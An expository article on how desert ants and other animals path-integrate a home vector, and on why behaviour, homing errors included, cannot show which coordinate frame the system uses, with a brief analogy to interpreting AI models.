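# Identifying a learned system's internal coordinate frame from its behaviour

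## Path integration and four ways to store the way home

An animal that knows the way to its nest might store it as two distances along fixed compass lines, or as one distance and an angle. These are different coordinate frames. A coordinate frame is the origin, the axes and the kind of numbers that a system uses to store a quantity. Two systems with different frames may behave the same way in every test that anyone gives them. Can an observer work out which frame each one uses from behaviour alone?

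Biologists who study navigation have argued over a version of this question for decades. Vickerstaff and Cheung (2010), in *Which coordinate system for modelling path integration?*, translated models built in four coordinate frames exactly into one another, so that all four produce the same paths. The same question arises for large AI models. Most people who use or test one see only its inputs and outputs, yet many make claims about what it represents internally. Whether outputs can support such claims depends on how many different internal representations would produce the same outputs.

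### Adding up one's own movements

Path integration means tracking one's position by adding up one's own movements. For each stretch of a journey, the animal needs to know which way it went and how far, and it adds that stretch to a running total. The total is the home vector, a stored estimate of where the animal is relative to home. With a good home vector, an animal can wander and then walk straight back, even if it recognises nothing on the way.

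Desert ants of the genus *Cataglyphis* are the standard example. The species *Cataglyphis fortis* forages more than a hundred metres from its underground nest, over flat North African salt pans with almost no landmarks. *Vector-based navigation in desert ants* (Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the ant depends almost entirely on path integration there. The ant gets direction mainly from the sky, and distance from its strides and the visual flow its motion creates.

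Experimenters can show that an ant carries a stored estimate of the way home by moving the ant. If they catch it at a feeding place and release it on unfamiliar ground, it walks in the direction and for the distance that would have taken it home from the feeder, then searches for the nest, as Wehner, Michel and Antonsen report in *Visual Navigation in Insects* (1996). Voegeli and colleagues describe an experiment in which ants were carried from the feeder directly to the nest entrance, where they could smell the nest and nestmates were running in and out. The ants still hurried off in the feeder-to-nest direction, away from the nest beside them, because the stored estimate resets to zero only when the ant is inside the nest.

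The evidence is weaker for flying insects. *Path integration and optic flow in flying insects* (Egelhaaf and Lindemann, 2025) reviews experiments in which honeybees reached food by a detour and then danced in the hive, which signals a direction and a distance to other bees. In several of these experiments, the dances gave the direction of the straight line to the food but the length of the whole detour. A bee that read both values from one vector would have signalled the straight-line distance instead. Behaviour can therefore count against a stored vector, at least as the source of the dance, but finding the frame of a vector that an animal does have is harder.

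### State, update rule and readout

Any system of this sort has a state, which is what it stores; an update rule, which determines how inputs change the state; and a readout, which turns the state into behaviour. In the ant, the state is the home vector, which takes only two numbers on flat ground. The ant does not keep a record of its route. *Calibration of vector navigation in desert ants* (Collett, Collett and Wehner, 1999) describes the home vector as an accumulator updated by a sun compass and an odometer. To return to a food site, the ant recalls the state it had there and compares it with the current one, in effect subtracting one vector from the other.

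Modellers have often neglected the readout. Vickerstaff and Cheung object to models that end with a module giving the distance and direction of home, because something would still have to read that output and turn it into movement. In their own treatment, the home vector controls turning and speed directly, by a rule taken from two German researchers, the Mittelstaedts. The animal turns left while home is on its left, turns right while home is on its right, and goes forwards while home is in front, so it doesn't need to work out an angle.

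An observer sees the ant's walk, which all three parts produce together. A different state, with a matching update rule and readout, might produce the same turn at the same moment.

### One position in four frames

Two choices give the four standard frames. A geocentric frame, which some authors call allocentric, has its origin at a fixed point on the ground, here the nest, and its axes along fixed directions on the ground. An egocentric frame has its origin in the animal's body, with one axis pointing forwards and the other left. Either frame can use Cartesian coordinates, which are distances along the two axes, or polar coordinates, which are a distance and an angle.

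The example animal is 3 m east and 4 m north of home, facing north. Angles increase anticlockwise from east in the geocentric frames and from straight ahead in the egocentric ones. The last column gives the values after the animal turns on the spot to face east.

| Frame | What the system stores | Facing north | Facing east |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geocentric Cartesian | the animal's distance east and north of home | (3, 4) | (3, 4) |
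| Geocentric polar | the animal's distance and direction from home | 5 m, 53.1° | 5 m, 53.1° |
| Egocentric Cartesian | home's distance ahead of the animal and to its left | (−4, 3) | (−3, −4) |
| Egocentric polar | home's distance and direction from the animal | 5 m, 143.1° | 5 m, 233.1° |

The signs can differ because geocentric values give the animal's position relative to home, while egocentric values give home's position relative to the animal. When the animal faces north, home is 4 m behind it and 3 m to its left, so home's egocentric coordinates are (−4, 3).

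The conversions are short. Let (x, y) and (r, θ) be the geocentric values, let the same letters with a dash be the egocentric ones, and let φ be the animal's heading, anticlockwise from east:

- From polar to Cartesian: x = r cos θ and y = r sin θ. In the other direction, r = √(x² + y²), and θ is the angle from the east axis to the point (x, y).
- From geocentric to egocentric, in Cartesian form: x′ = −x cos φ − y sin φ and y′ = x sin φ − y cos φ.
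- From geocentric to egocentric, in polar form: r′ = r and θ′ = θ + 180° − φ.

For an animal facing north, φ is 90°, so the Cartesian formulas reduce to x′ = −y = −4 and y′ = x = 3. The polar formula gives 53.1° + 180° − 90° = 143.1°.

Heading is used only to convert between geocentric and egocentric values and is not part of the home vector. An animal that knows only that home is 4 m behind it and 3 m to its left could be anywhere on a circle of radius 5 m around home, with a different heading at each point. To remember a feeder, an ant can store its geocentric home vector there, which gives it the position it needs to return. With an egocentric vector, it must also store its heading at that moment, or keep a separate vector for every site and update them all as it walks.

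### Static and dynamic vectors

Many neural network models of path integration store more than two numbers and fit none of the four frames exactly. Vickerstaff and Cheung therefore define broader classes. A static-vector code consists of two or more distances, each along a direction that stays fixed within the frame. Cartesian codes are the simplest case, but the axes of a static-vector code need not be perpendicular. With one axis pointing east and the other 60° anticlockwise from it, the animal at (3, 4) is 0.69 m along the first and 4.62 m along the second. Any two non-parallel directions work, and adding more axes makes the code redundant. In an egocentric static-vector code, the axes stay fixed to the body, so they rotate relative to the ground when the animal turns.

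In a dynamic-vector code, at least one distance is measured along a direction that the system itself updates. Polar codes are dynamic-vector codes because the distance r is measured along the current direction θ. They are awkward at the home position, where r is zero and θ has no definite value.

Models are easy to misclassify. In a network that Wittmann and Schwegler published in 1995, a ring of neurons holds a wave of activity. Vickerstaff and Cheung class the network as geocentric and static because each neuron stands for one fixed compass direction and every new step is added to the ring as another wave. The network looks polar because the height of the wave gives the distance and the position of its peak gives the direction, but any two neurons a quarter of the ring apart also give a pair of Cartesian coordinates. Hartmann and Wehner's model, published the same year, uses a dynamic-vector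 code, with a chain of neurons for distance and a separate ring for direction. Getting Cartesian values from it takes further computation.

Some static-vector models also store traces of the route. In networks by Kim and Hallam (2000) and by Bernardet and colleagues (2008), walking east raises the activity of the neurons for east, and walking back west raises the activity of those for west without lowering the activity for east. Two animals with such a network could stand on the same spot, with the same way home, and have different internal states because they came by different routes.

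### Compass readings and summed turns

The animal also needs to know which way it is heading. An allothetic cue gives the heading directly, from an outside compass such as the sun. With idiothetic cues, the animal has to estimate its heading by adding up its turns. Researchers define these terms differently. Egelhaaf and Lindemann classify cues by whether the information comes from the environment or from the animal's own movement. Vickerstaff and Cheung classify them by whether the animal has to add up its turns, because errors accumulate when it does. On their definition, the sweep of the scene across a turning eye is idiothetic, even though the light comes from outside, because it indicates only how fast the animal is turning.

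The kind of directional cue a system uses does not determine the frame of its home vector. Absolute heading is simplest to use for updating a geocentric vector, and turning rate for updating an egocentric one. But a system can add up turns to get a heading, or subtract successive compass readings to get a turn. Showing that ants steer by the sky therefore does not establish that their home vector is geocentric.

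### Who chose which frame, and why

The frame determines what the nervous system has to compute, but most modellers did not argue for their choice. Vickerstaff and Cheung examined more than a dozen models and found that the typical one adopts a single frame without reviewing the alternatives.

Jander published the first mathematical model in 1957. It stored only one number, an average of the animal's heading relative to a light, and its geometry was wrong. Horst and Marie-Luise Mittelstaedt got the geometry right in 1973 with a geocentric Cartesian model. Their frame came out of earlier work on how animals hold a course. Fish that deviate from an outside cue turn back with a strength that roughly follows a sine curve, and Horst Mittelstaedt had proposed that animals split directions into a sine and a cosine part. Multiplying each part by walking speed and summing over time gives x and y.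 This is an indirect reason for choosing a Cartesian frame, and later recordings gave it mixed support. Some neurons in leeches and crickets have a sine-like response to the direction of touch or air flow, but the responses of cricket neurons to polarised skylight repeat every 180°, and the model needs 360°.

In 1988, Müller and Wehner modelled path integration in desert ants using geocentric polar coordinates. They started from Jander's idea of an average heading, apparently because they suspected that the ant computes something simpler than the correct geometry. Their model reproduced the systematic mistakes that ants make on the way home, which was the best argument yet for a particular model. It was a weaker argument for the polar frame, because they did not check whether the same model, rewritten in another frame, would make the same mistakes. Wehner and colleagues later gave a related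 warning against mistaking an algorithm that describes an animal's performance for the mechanism that produces it.

Benhamou did the most to develop the egocentric polar frame. In 1990 he and his colleagues argued that an animal could store several goals independently in this frame, and so would not need a map. The independence is doubtful, because goals that the animal updates with the same movement signals share a coordinate system. In 1995 Benhamou and Séguinot tried to translate five existing models into egocentric polar form. Their main reason was that, from the animal's point of view, memorising home "is likely to be an egocentric coding process", which nearly assumes the conclusion. They also cited work on the caudate nucleus, but three of the five models concerned arthropods, which lack that brain region. They dismissed the Mittelstaedts' model because their method could not easily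 convert it.

That left egocentric Cartesian coordinates, which Merkle, Rost and Alt took up in *Egocentric Path Integration Models and their Application to Desert Arthropods* (2006). They argued that axes along the body are natural for an arthropod, since its senses and legs belong to its body, and that the update rule in this frame is linear in the stored values, with no sines, cosines or divisions. They are right about the update rule, but concede that its simplicity does not make the model more likely to be true of real animals. The argument from the body is weaker than it sounds, because a compass sense is also in the body but gives an absolute heading, which a geocentric system can use more directly.

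The disagreement was harder to see because "egocentric" was used in more than one sense. Wehner and colleagues call path integration egocentric, meaning that the animal gathers the information as it moves rather than from landmarks. But their diagram shows the animal's distance and direction from the nest, which is a geocentric polar vector. Benhamou cited them in 1997 in support of an egocentric frame.

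Vickerstaff and Di Paolo had tried in 2005 to leave the choice open. They used a genetic algorithm, a computer procedure modelled on natural selection, to design small neural networks for finding the way home. Every home vector they found in the resulting networks was geocentric Cartesian. But in most runs they had supplied the kind of compass input that the Mittelstaedts' update rule requires, or something close to it, and they never tested turning-rate sensors in place of a compass.

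## Why different coordinate frames produce the same path

Most of these arguments for a frame start from what animals do, or from which calculation looks simplest. Behaviour supports them less than their authors hoped, because different internal codes can produce the same behaviour. This is true of any system with a state, an update rule and a readout, not just ants. If we re-encode the state with an invertible map, which is a conversion that a second conversion can undo exactly, and rewrite the update rule and the readout to fit the new code, the outputs cannot change.

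### The general argument

Let z be the state, u the input at one time step, T the update rule and D the readout. At each step the system produces the output D(z) and replaces z with T(z, u). Now pick an invertible map f and build another system that stores w = f(z) instead. It needs these rules:

- Readout: produce D(f⁻¹(w)).
- Update: replace w with f(T(f⁻¹(w), u)).

The new system decodes its state, applies the old rule and encodes the result. If it starts with w = f(z), decoding gives z, so both systems produce D(z). After the update, w is f of the new z, so the outputs agree at the next step and every step after that. An observer still can't tell the systems apart if their inputs also depend on their own movements, as an animal's do. Both systems make the same first movement, so they receive the same next input and make the same next movement.

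This holds whether or not T is a good rule, so the re-encoded system makes the same mistakes as the original. Engineers rely on the same fact for linear systems, where f is an invertible matrix.

Psychologists faced this problem in the 1970s when they argued over whether people store mental images in a picture-like form or as abstract descriptions. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour could not settle the matter, because any test of a representation also tests some process that works on it. In one of his examples, people see a tilted letter and decide whether it is normal or a mirror image. In a picture model, a person mentally rotates a grid of filled and empty squares in small steps until the letter is upright, then compares it with a stored letter. In a descriptive model, the person holds a list of lines with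 their angles to an axis, and changes those angles in the same small steps. The steps match one for one, so the two models can produce the same answers and response times.

The proof requires the new code to keep every distinction the old one makes, because otherwise f has no inverse. To match response times, each translated step must also take as long as the original, even though its literal form adds decoding and encoding. Anderson thought this mattered little in practice, since a translated rule usually has a simpler direct form. In the letter task, for example, an angle can be changed without rebuilding the picture.

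Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem did not support these conclusions. He rejected the assumption that an invertible function connects the corresponding states of rival theories, and argued that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively. His objection was fair for mental imagery because, by Anderson's own account, no existing model came close to explaining the data, so neither camp had a complete theory to translate. The equivalence argument is stronger for path integration, because Vickerstaff and Cheung could write down the invertible function.

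A modeller can change a simulated animal's behaviour by changing the coordinate frame its neurons use and leaving everything else alone. *Allocentric flocking* (2025) simulates animals whose neurons represent directions relative either to the body or to the world, to study how the choice affects individuals and the group. If activity stays at the same place on a ring of neurons while the animal turns, it represents a new direction in the world when the ring is body-centred, but the same direction as before when the ring is world-centred. The modeller could remove this difference by also rewriting the rules for moving the activity.

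### Heading belongs to the map

For path integration, f is the conversion between any two of the four frames. Converting between Cartesian and polar values requires only the home vector. Converting between geocentric and egocentric values also requires the heading φ, so f must act on both, mapping (x, y, φ) to (x′, y′, φ). This conversion can be inverted only if φ is known, using x = −x′ cos φ + y′ sin φ and y = −x′ sin φ − y′ cos φ.

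An animal can track its heading by adding up its turns, which makes heading part of its state, or it can read its heading from a compass at every moment. Vickerstaff and Cheung point out that geocentric path integration works with either method, contrary to Benhamou's 1997 claim that it needs an external reference direction and egocentric path integration does not. An animal without a compass can treat the direction it faced on leaving the nest as "east", add up its turns from there, and keep geocentric coordinates along those axes, so an experimenter can't identify the frame by taking the compass away. Hartmann and Wehner's network uses summed turns in this way.

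An animal that only has to get home does not need to store its heading. It can steer by an egocentric vector to home and update that vector from its turning rate and speed. A geocentric system that adds up its turns stores three numbers (x, y and φ) and an egocentric one stores two, yet both produce the same path home. An invertible map between two systems' states is therefore sufficient for equal behaviour but not necessary, because a system's state may include information that never affects what it does.

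### The update rules

Let s be the animal's forward speed and ω its turning rate, positive for a left turn and measured in radians per second. Vickerstaff and Cheung give these rules for keeping the home vector up to date:

| Frame | Update rule |
|---|---|
| Geocentric Cartesian | dx/dt = s cos φ and dy/dt = s sin φ |
| Geocentric polar | dr/dt = s cos(φ − θ) and dθ/dt = (s/r) sin(φ − θ) |
| Egocentric Cartesian | dx′/dt = ωy′ − s and dy′/dt = −ωx′ |
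| Egocentric polar | dr′/dt = −s cos θ′ and dθ′/dt = (s/r′) sin θ′ − ω |

The geocentric Cartesian pair is the definition of moving at speed s in direction φ. The other pairs follow from it by calculus.

To find how the polar distance r changes, we differentiate r² = x² + y², which gives r dr/dt = x dx/dt + y dy/dt. Substituting x = r cos θ, y = r sin θ and the Cartesian rates turns the right-hand side into rs(cos θ cos φ + sin θ sin φ), which equals rs cos(φ − θ). Dividing by r gives dr/dt = s cos(φ − θ).

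For the polar angle, differentiating x = r cos θ and y = r sin θ and combining the results gives x dy/dt − y dx/dt = r² dθ/dt. The same substitutions turn the left-hand side into rs(cos θ sin φ − sin θ cos φ) = rs sin(φ − θ). Dividing by r² gives dθ/dt = (s/r) sin(φ − θ).

The angle φ − θ is the difference between the direction the animal is walking and the direction straight away from home. If the animal walks straight away from home, the angle is zero, so r grows at the rate s and θ stays the same. If it walks at right angles to that direction, r is momentarily constant and θ changes at the rate s/r.

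Differentiating the formulas that turn x and y into x′ and y′ gives the egocentric Cartesian pair, after most terms cancel. Relative to the animal, home moves backwards at speed s as the animal walks forwards, and rotates around it to the right as the animal turns left. In polar form, the same turn reduces θ′ at the rate ω and doesn't change the distance.

Vickerstaff and Cheung also checked the algebra by computer. They ran all four sets of equations from a range of starting conditions, in time steps of a hundredth of a second, and got equivalent trajectories.

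### A short walk and the turn for home

The example animal stood 3 m east and 4 m north of home, facing north. It now walks 2 m north and turns on the spot to face east. It then heads home by the Mittelstaedts' rule, turning towards the side where home lies. In egocentric Cartesian form, the turning rate is ky′, where k is a positive constant. The last column gives the rule in each frame and the resulting turning rate when the animal faces east.

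| Frame | After 2 m north | After turning to face east | Turning rate towards home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geocentric Cartesian | (3, 6) | (3, 6) | k(x sin φ − y cos φ) = −6k |
| Geocentric polar | 6.71 m, 63.4° | 6.71 m, 63.4° | kr sin(φ − θ) = −6k |
| Egocentric Cartesian | (−6, 3) | (−3, −6) | ky′ = −6k |
| Egocentric polar | 6.71 m, 153.4° | 6.71 m, 243.4° | kr′ sin θ′ = −6k |

The minus sign means a right turn. The size of the turn is also the same in every frame. In the geocentric frames, home lies at 63.4° + 180° = 243.4° and the animal faces 0°, while in the egocentric frames, home lies 243.4° from straight ahead. Either way, the shorter turn is 360° − 243.4° = 116.6° to the right.

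Suppose the animal makes this turn on the spot. The turning rate starts at 6k, rises to 6.71k when home is exactly to the right, and falls towards zero as home comes round to the front. If home were exactly behind, the rule would give no turn, but the slightest deviation to either side would start one. The full rule also sets the speed in proportion to x′, so an animal free to walk would at first back up, since home is behind it. Vickerstaff and Cheung treat this as a generic steering rule, not a realistic account of an ant. Many other steering rules could also bring an animal home, even though there is only one correct way to update its home vector.

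The same walk takes more computation in some frames than in others. In geocentric Cartesian coordinates, the animal adds 2 to y. In geocentric polar coordinates, its new distance from home is √(5² + 2² + 2 × 5 × 2 × cos 36.9°) = 6.71 m, where 36.9° is the angle between north and its old direction from home, and its angle grows by 10.3°. If it held its starting rates of change in distance and angle constant for the whole 2 m, it would wrongly get 6.60 m and 66.9°, because those rates change as it walks.

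Frames other than the four standard ones also produce the same path. With axes pointing east and 60° anticlockwise from east, the animal's coordinates change from (0.69, 4.62) to (−0.46, 6.93), which again puts it 3 m east and 6 m north. Vickerstaff and Cheung give an exact update rule for any number of such axes, provided neighbouring axes are not parallel. They also show that, in a large enough ring of direction-sensitive neurons, the exact shape of each neuron's response does not matter as long as it is symmetric. Without noise, therefore, the number of axes in a static-vector code cannot be inferred from a path.

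The steering rule is simplest in egocentric Cartesian form, but an animal that steers this way need not store its home vector in that form. Since x sin φ − y cos φ is the formula for y′, an animal with a geocentric vector can calculate y′ whenever it needs to turn and never store it. Fruit flies make a similar conversion. *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal* (2024) describes neurons whose activity signals a goal direction relative to the world, which the brain then converts into a steering command relative to the body. That goal has a direction but no distance, so it isn't a full home vector, but it shows a brain using different frames for a goal and for steering.

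### A search that looks egocentric

An ant that reaches the end of its home vector without finding the nest searches in loops, which grow over time and keep returning it to the place where the nest should be. A steadily widening spiral would cover the ground most efficiently, but an ant that missed the entrance on its first pass would never come back to it.

Vickerstaff and Cheung produce such a search by changing the homing rule slightly. The animal walks at constant speed, and the home vector sets how quickly the turning rate changes, instead of setting the turning rate itself:

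dω/dt = k₁y′ − k₂ω

The term with k₂ damps the turning. For an animal that stands still and only turns, the rule becomes the equation of a damped pendulum:

d²θ′/dt² + k₂ dθ′/dt + k₁r′ sin θ′ = 0

The animal's body swings like a pendulum until it points towards home. The equivalent of gravity is k₁r′, which grows with the distance from home. In the paper's example, k₁ is 2.80, k₂ is 1.31 and the speed is 1 m/s. At 10 m from home, a small swing takes about 1.2 seconds, so the animal lines up with home before it has walked far. At 1 m, a swing takes about 4 seconds, long enough to walk 4 m, so the animal overshoots and loops round.

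With these values, the animal spends half its search within 1 m of home. Its loops do not repeat, even without random disturbance, because the system is chaotic. The time it spends at each distance follows a roughly bell-shaped curve, as in real ants, though the fine details of the paths do not match. One rule can therefore produce both the straight run home and the search, so a change in how an ant walks need not mean it has switched to a separate search programme.

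This simulated animal's search rule came from one of the networks that Vickerstaff and Di Paolo had obtained with their genetic algorithm. The network stored a geocentric Cartesian vector and read a compass. However, an observer who filmed the animal and looked for the simplest equations that predict its path would need only three quantities, x′, y′ and ω. The compass heading is not needed because the search has no preferred direction on the ground. A geocentric description needs four quantities, x, y, φ and ω. The observer would naturally but wrongly conclude that the animal has a turning sensor and an egocentric home vector, because the simplest description of its behaviour is in a different frame from the one the network used.

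Real ants can also search lopsidedly. When experimenters repeatedly created a mismatch between the ants' home vectors and the true position of the nest, the ants shifted their searches in the direction that compensated for it. Vickerstaff and Cheung infer that geocentric information influences the search. That seems right, but it doesn't show which frame the home vector uses. An ant could store the correction as a direction on the ground, convert it with its compass, and apply it to an egocentric vector.

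### Where the translation breaks down

The polar angle is undefined at home, so the conversion from polar to Cartesian values has no inverse there. Near home, the angle is defined but can change very quickly. Desert ants walk at about 0.33 m/s. If one passes home at a distance of 1 m, its polar angle changes at up to 19° per second. At 1 cm, this rises to about 1,900° per second, and if the ant walks straight over home, the angle jumps by 180° at once.

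The jump in the angle does no harm mathematically, since the path comes out right on both sides of it, but it might cause trouble in a nervous system. Hartmann and Wehner's network holds the angle as a patch of activity that shifts around a ring of neurons, and Vickerstaff and Cheung doubt that the patch could jump to the opposite side. Hartmann and Wehner had expected the angle to change slowly unless the ant ran around its nest. But searching ants repeatedly run over the place where they expect the nest, which is a harder case for the network. Maurer's 1998 polar-like network has no such shifting circuit and might manage the jump, but he did not test it in this case.

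Suppose that ants steered badly for a moment each time they crossed home. A polar code with an angle that was slow to update would explain this, but by the general argument, so would a Cartesian code whose rules included the same lag. The path alone therefore couldn't show which code the ants used. Most people would reasonably find the Cartesian explanation contrived, but their reason would come from beliefs about what nervous systems do easily.

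A breakdown at home can also come from the steering rule rather than the frame. In *A simple mathematical model using centred loops and random perturbations*, Waldner and Merkle (2018) simulate an ant whose direction of travel, relative to the line from home, turns by a fixed angle at each step, so its path curves into loops. A correction brings the loops back to the centre, and random disturbances vary their size. They wrote the model in polar coordinates and then translated it into Cartesian ones. In both versions the ant has to start slightly off centre, because the steering rule refers to the line from home, which has no direction at (0, 0).

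The networks of Kim and Hallam and of Bernardet and colleagues do not meet the invertibility condition anywhere, because they also record the route, so their state can't be recovered from the home vector alone. But if the readout only adds the stored distances as vectors, opposite directions cancel and the result is an ordinary home vector. The record of the route then doesn't affect the walk.

If a readout does use the extra record, behaviour can reveal it. Ants search a wider area after a longer foraging journey. Once an ant has run off its home vector, the vector is zero however long the journey was, so the ant must also remember something else, perhaps the distance it walked or the time since it left. Behaviour can show that a state distinguishes long journeys from short ones without showing how it encodes the difference. This follows Anderson's condition that a rival code must keep the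 distinctions that matter for behaviour but can keep them in any form.

### What each frame costs to run

The general argument shows that a translated rule exists, but not that it is easy to compute. The table lists what a system needs in order to carry out the calculation in each frame, using the update rules above and the Mittelstaedts' steering rule.

| Frame | Update rule uses | Fastest change in the stored values | Steering also needs |
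|---|---|---|---|
| Geocentric Cartesian | speed and heading | the animal's own speed | heading |
| Geocentric polar | speed, heading and the stored values | no limit near home | heading |
| Egocentric Cartesian | speed, turning rate and the stored values | grows with distance from home | nothing |
| Egocentric polar | speed, turning rate and the stored values | no limit near home | nothing |

The main disadvantage of an egocentric Cartesian vector is that it must be updated whenever the animal turns. When the animal turns on the spot, the stored coordinates move around a circle whose radius is the distance from home. At 100 m from home, one full turn in a second changes them at 628 m/s, while a geocentric Cartesian vector does not change at all. *Cataglyphis albicans* ants can turn at up to 4,000° per second during nest search, which would change the egocentric coordinates at about 70 m/s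 even at 1 m from home.

Vickerstaff and Cheung suggest that, if rapid changes to an egocentric vector use energy or add errors, an animal with such a vector should avoid turning when it is far from the nest. Desert ants follow winding paths even when they are far out. This is only weak evidence against an egocentric vector, because Vickerstaff and Cheung do not measure the energy use or the errors, and an ant may have good reasons to wind about while looking for food.

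The frames also differ in whether their updates need feedback. In geocentric Cartesian coordinates, the update to x doesn't depend on the current x or y. In the other frames, each update depends on stored values, so the nervous system has to feed them back into the calculation. However, a geocentric system needs the heading whenever the animal steers.

How convenient a frame is also depends on what else the animal does. Ants can recognise a familiar route while facing forwards and then follow it while walking backwards. *Updating an allocentric goal from lateralised egocentric visual memories* (2026) attributes this to ants converting body-centred visual memories into a world-centred direction, which stays useful whichever way the body points.

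For these reasons, Vickerstaff and Cheung favour a geocentric static-vector code, such as a Cartesian one, for animals with a compass. If the animal senses only its turning rate, they find egocentric Cartesian coordinates the simplest to update. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* (2021), which maps the connections between neurons in a fruit fly's navigation centre, concentrates on geocentric static-vector models, partly because of such theoretical advantages and partly because the wiring suggests them.

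These arguments about what evolution is likely to have built can make one frame more probable than another before anyone watches an animal. If every frame predicts the same path, watching the animal doesn't change those probabilities. A frame's drawbacks could still show up in behaviour if they led to mistakes. These could be systematic, such as those caused by a home vector that fades with time, or random, which *Finding the Way with a Noisy Brain* (2010) examines.

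## What systematic homing errors reveal

An animal's mistakes seem to reveal more about its coordinate frame than its successes do, because a correct home vector produces the same walk however the animal worked it out. The useful mistakes are systematic ones, which remain when researchers average over many animals on the same trip. Desert ants make at least two such mistakes. They set off for home in slightly the wrong direction after a trip with a bend in it, and they stop too soon after a long straight trip.

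### Two errors measured in channels

Müller and Wehner measured the first error in the 1988 work that introduced their polar model. They trained ants to reach a feeder through two connected straight channels. The channels were 10 m and then 5 m long, 5 m and then 10 m, or 10 m each, and the bend between them ranged from none to a full reversal. They then released the ants on a distant test field and found that, on average, the ants turned too far.

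When an ant has gone 10 m north and then 5 m east, home lies 26.6° west of south. A curve that Vickerstaff and Cheung fitted to the measurements instead gives a heading of about 37° west of south. If the ant started from the feeder, it would cross its outward route about 3.4 m north of the nest.

Sommer and Wehner (2003), in *The ant's estimation of distance travelled*, measured the second error. They trained ants in straight channels at seven distances from 0.5 m to 50 m, then moved each ant from the feeder to a longer, parallel channel with no nest in it. They tested 25 ants at each distance, each ant once, and noted every point where it turned round during five minutes of searching. The average of these points, the search centre, indicates where the ant expected the nest. On their fitted curve, the search centre was at 9.6 m for ants that had walked 10 m, 22.3 m for those that had walked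 25 m, and 39.6 m for those that had walked 50 m.

A straight line fits these results badly, so the ants were not shortening every metre by the same fraction. Two curves fit almost equally well. One describes a stored distance that gradually decays. The other is logarithmic, so each new metre counts for less the further the ant has gone. Up to 50 m the two curves differ by at most 12 cm. At 200 m, which is within the foraging range of this species on the largest salt pans, the decay curve predicts a search at about 86 m and the logarithmic curve at about 101 m.

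### A home vector that fades

Engineers call a running total that decays in proportion to its size a leaky integrator. In geocentric Cartesian coordinates, the update rule gains one term for each coordinate:

dx/dt = s cos φ − kx and dy/dt = s sin φ − ky

If the decay rate k is 0.01 per second, an ant that stands still loses about 1% of its home vector every second.

A leak can cause both errors. On a long straight trip, the ant's record of the early metres has faded by the time it turns for home. If the trip has a bend, the record of the first leg has faded more than that of the second, so the vector points in the wrong direction. At the decay rate fitted to the L-shaped channels, the ant in the example stores its 10 m north as 5.8 m and its 5 m east as 4.4 m, which gives the heading of 37°.

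Vickerstaff and Di Paolo proposed this mechanism in 2005 with a geocentric Cartesian vector, and Merkle and colleagues independently proposed it in 2006 with an egocentric Cartesian one. Vickerstaff and Cheung proved that the two models predict exactly the same errors on every possible journey, so the good fit reported in either paper does not support its frame over the other.

| Frame | What the leak adds to the update rule |
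|---|---|
| Geocentric Cartesian | −kx to dx/dt and −ky to dy/dt |
| Geocentric polar | −kr to dr/dt and nothing to dθ/dt |
| Egocentric Cartesian | −kx′ to dx′/dt and −ky′ to dy′/dt |
| Egocentric polar | −kr′ to dr′/dt and nothing to dθ′/dt |

The egocentric coordinates x′ and y′ are sums of x and y, each multiplied by a sine or cosine of the heading. If decay shrinks both x and y by 1%, it therefore shrinks x′ and y′ by 1% too. In polar form, the same decay shortens the vector by 1% without changing its direction.

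A leak that doesn't act directly on the angle can still make an ant head in the wrong direction, because the angle changes at the rate (s/r) sin(φ − θ). Once the leak has made r too small, every later step changes the angle too much.

The absence of systematic errors is just as hard to interpret. Vickerstaff and Di Paolo used a genetic algorithm that rewarded efficient homing to produce a network whose neurons leaked. The network's record of old steps faded, but it scaled down each new step to match, so the simulated animal made no systematic errors. It made errors like those of the ants only when the researchers disabled this compensation.

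### Two decay rates for one ant

The two experiments require very different decay rates, which is a serious problem for the leak. At a walking speed of 0.33 m/s, Vickerstaff and Cheung get k = 0.0185 per second from the L-shaped channels and k = 0.00171 per second from the straight ones. Half of a stored distance fades in 37 seconds at the first rate and in nearly seven minutes at the second.

A straight trip of 100 m shows how the calculation works. After walking for a time t, the ant has a stored distance of

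r = (s/k)(1 − e^(−kt))

The trip takes 303 seconds, and with the slower rate s/k is 193 m, so the ant reaches the feeder with about 78 m in store. On the way home, the stored distance shrinks because the ant is walking and also because it is still leaking: dr/dt = −s − kr. It reaches zero after the ant has walked

(s/k) ln(1 + kr/s)

which is about 65 m. The ant therefore starts to search roughly 35 m short of the nest. This is an extrapolation, since Sommer and Wehner's longest trip was 50 m.

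Neither rate works for the other experiment:

| Prediction | k = 0.0185 | k = 0.00171 |
|---|---|---|
| Excess turn after 10 m, a 90° bend and 5 m | 10.4° | 0.9° |
| Distance walked home after 50 m straight | 11.8 m | 39.7 m |

Merkle and colleagues found a smaller mismatch. Their fits give s/k as 18 m for the L-shaped channels and about 90 m for the straight ones, a factor of five compared with Vickerstaff and Cheung's eleven. Most of the difference comes from how the two analyses handle the return trip. Merkle and colleagues assume that the ant searches at the distance it had stored at the feeder. Vickerstaff and Cheung let the leak continue on the way home, so a slower leak can produce the same shortfall. Their assumption seems better if the leak is a property of the store, but the mismatch is large either way.

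A pause at the feeder would not explain the ants' error in direction, because it would shrink both parts of the vector equally and leave its direction unchanged. A pause at the bend could change the direction, but at the slower rate it would have to last more than three and a half minutes to turn the example ant's heading to 37°. Merkle and colleagues think some of the error most likely arises during the turn itself.

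A leak that runs at a constant rate also conflicts with evidence cited by Merkle and colleagues that desert ants retain a home vector for several days without using it. Even at the slower rate, a stored distance of 78 m would fall to about 17 cm in an hour. Any leak must therefore slow down or stop when the ant isn't travelling, perhaps because it depends on distance walked and not on time.

All of this evidence against a single constant leak is equally strong in all four frames, so researchers have learned something from the errors about the rule that ants follow, but nothing about the coordinates in which they follow it.

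### Other rules that produce the errors

Müller and Wehner themselves attributed the errors to approximate trigonometry. Their polar update rule replaces the cosine with straight-line segments and the sine with a polynomial. For example, a line that falls from 1 at 0° to 0 at 90° gives 0.5 at 45°, where the cosine is 0.71. With suitable parameters, the rule reproduces the errors after L-shaped trips. On a perfectly straight trip it gives the right distance, so it can't by itself explain why ants stop short.

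Merkle and colleagues simulated random 20 m outings to compare the rules on more natural journeys. Müller and Wehner's rule and the leak placed the supposed nest in nearly the same positions, in front of the real one. But the rules are not equivalent, because the leak needed a time constant (1/k) of 300 seconds to match the other rule on these paths, whereas the L-shaped channels had required 90 seconds at the assumed walking speed. The rules also differ on nearly straight paths, where the leak's error is largest and the error from Müller and Wehner's rule declines.

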